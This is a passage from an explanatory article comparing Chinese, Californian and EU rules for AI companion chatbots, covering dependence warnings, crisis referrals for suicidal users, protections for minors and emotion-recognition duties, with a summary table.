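The Measures also implicitly require a way to recognise dependence. Providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence, and if they discover signs of it, they must remind the user with a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI. The Measures don't define those signs. A separate reminder, due after every two hours of continuous use, only requires tracking time.

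These duties apply to text as well as images, sound and video, and the Measures don't require a camera, so a provider could try to meet them using only users' words. The rules on children may matter more for UBTECH. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. UBTECH would have to follow both rules if it donates robots to children who grow up apart from their parents.

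### California responds to what users express

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, depends less on inference. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. Xin (2026) compares Chinese and American rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and concludes that American law intervenes only in extremes such as suicide and self-harm and leaves the rest to users' choices.

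The trigger is what a user expresses, so the operator doesn't have to work out what a silent user feels. The software still has to interpret language, since "I could have died of embarrassment" mentions death without suggesting danger. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number alone won't show how many referrals were false alarms, or how many users in danger received none.

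The table compares how the rules apply to the two kinds of companion.

| Rule | Infers emotion from face, voice or pulse | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban at work and in education | Applies, with medical and safety exceptions | Probably doesn't apply |
| EU duty to inform | Disclose the emotion recognition | Disclose that the user is talking to an AI |
| EU high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Don't apply on grounds of emotion recognition |
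| Chinese Measures | Identify risks, respond to extreme moods, warn about dependence | The same |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts | The same |

A company that sells a companion in China, California and Europe could therefore try to meet the Chinese and Californian duties by analysing words alone, which would avoid most of the European rules on emotion recognition. If it adds a camera to infer feelings, it takes on more duties in Europe, though neither the Chinese nor the Californian law requires a camera.
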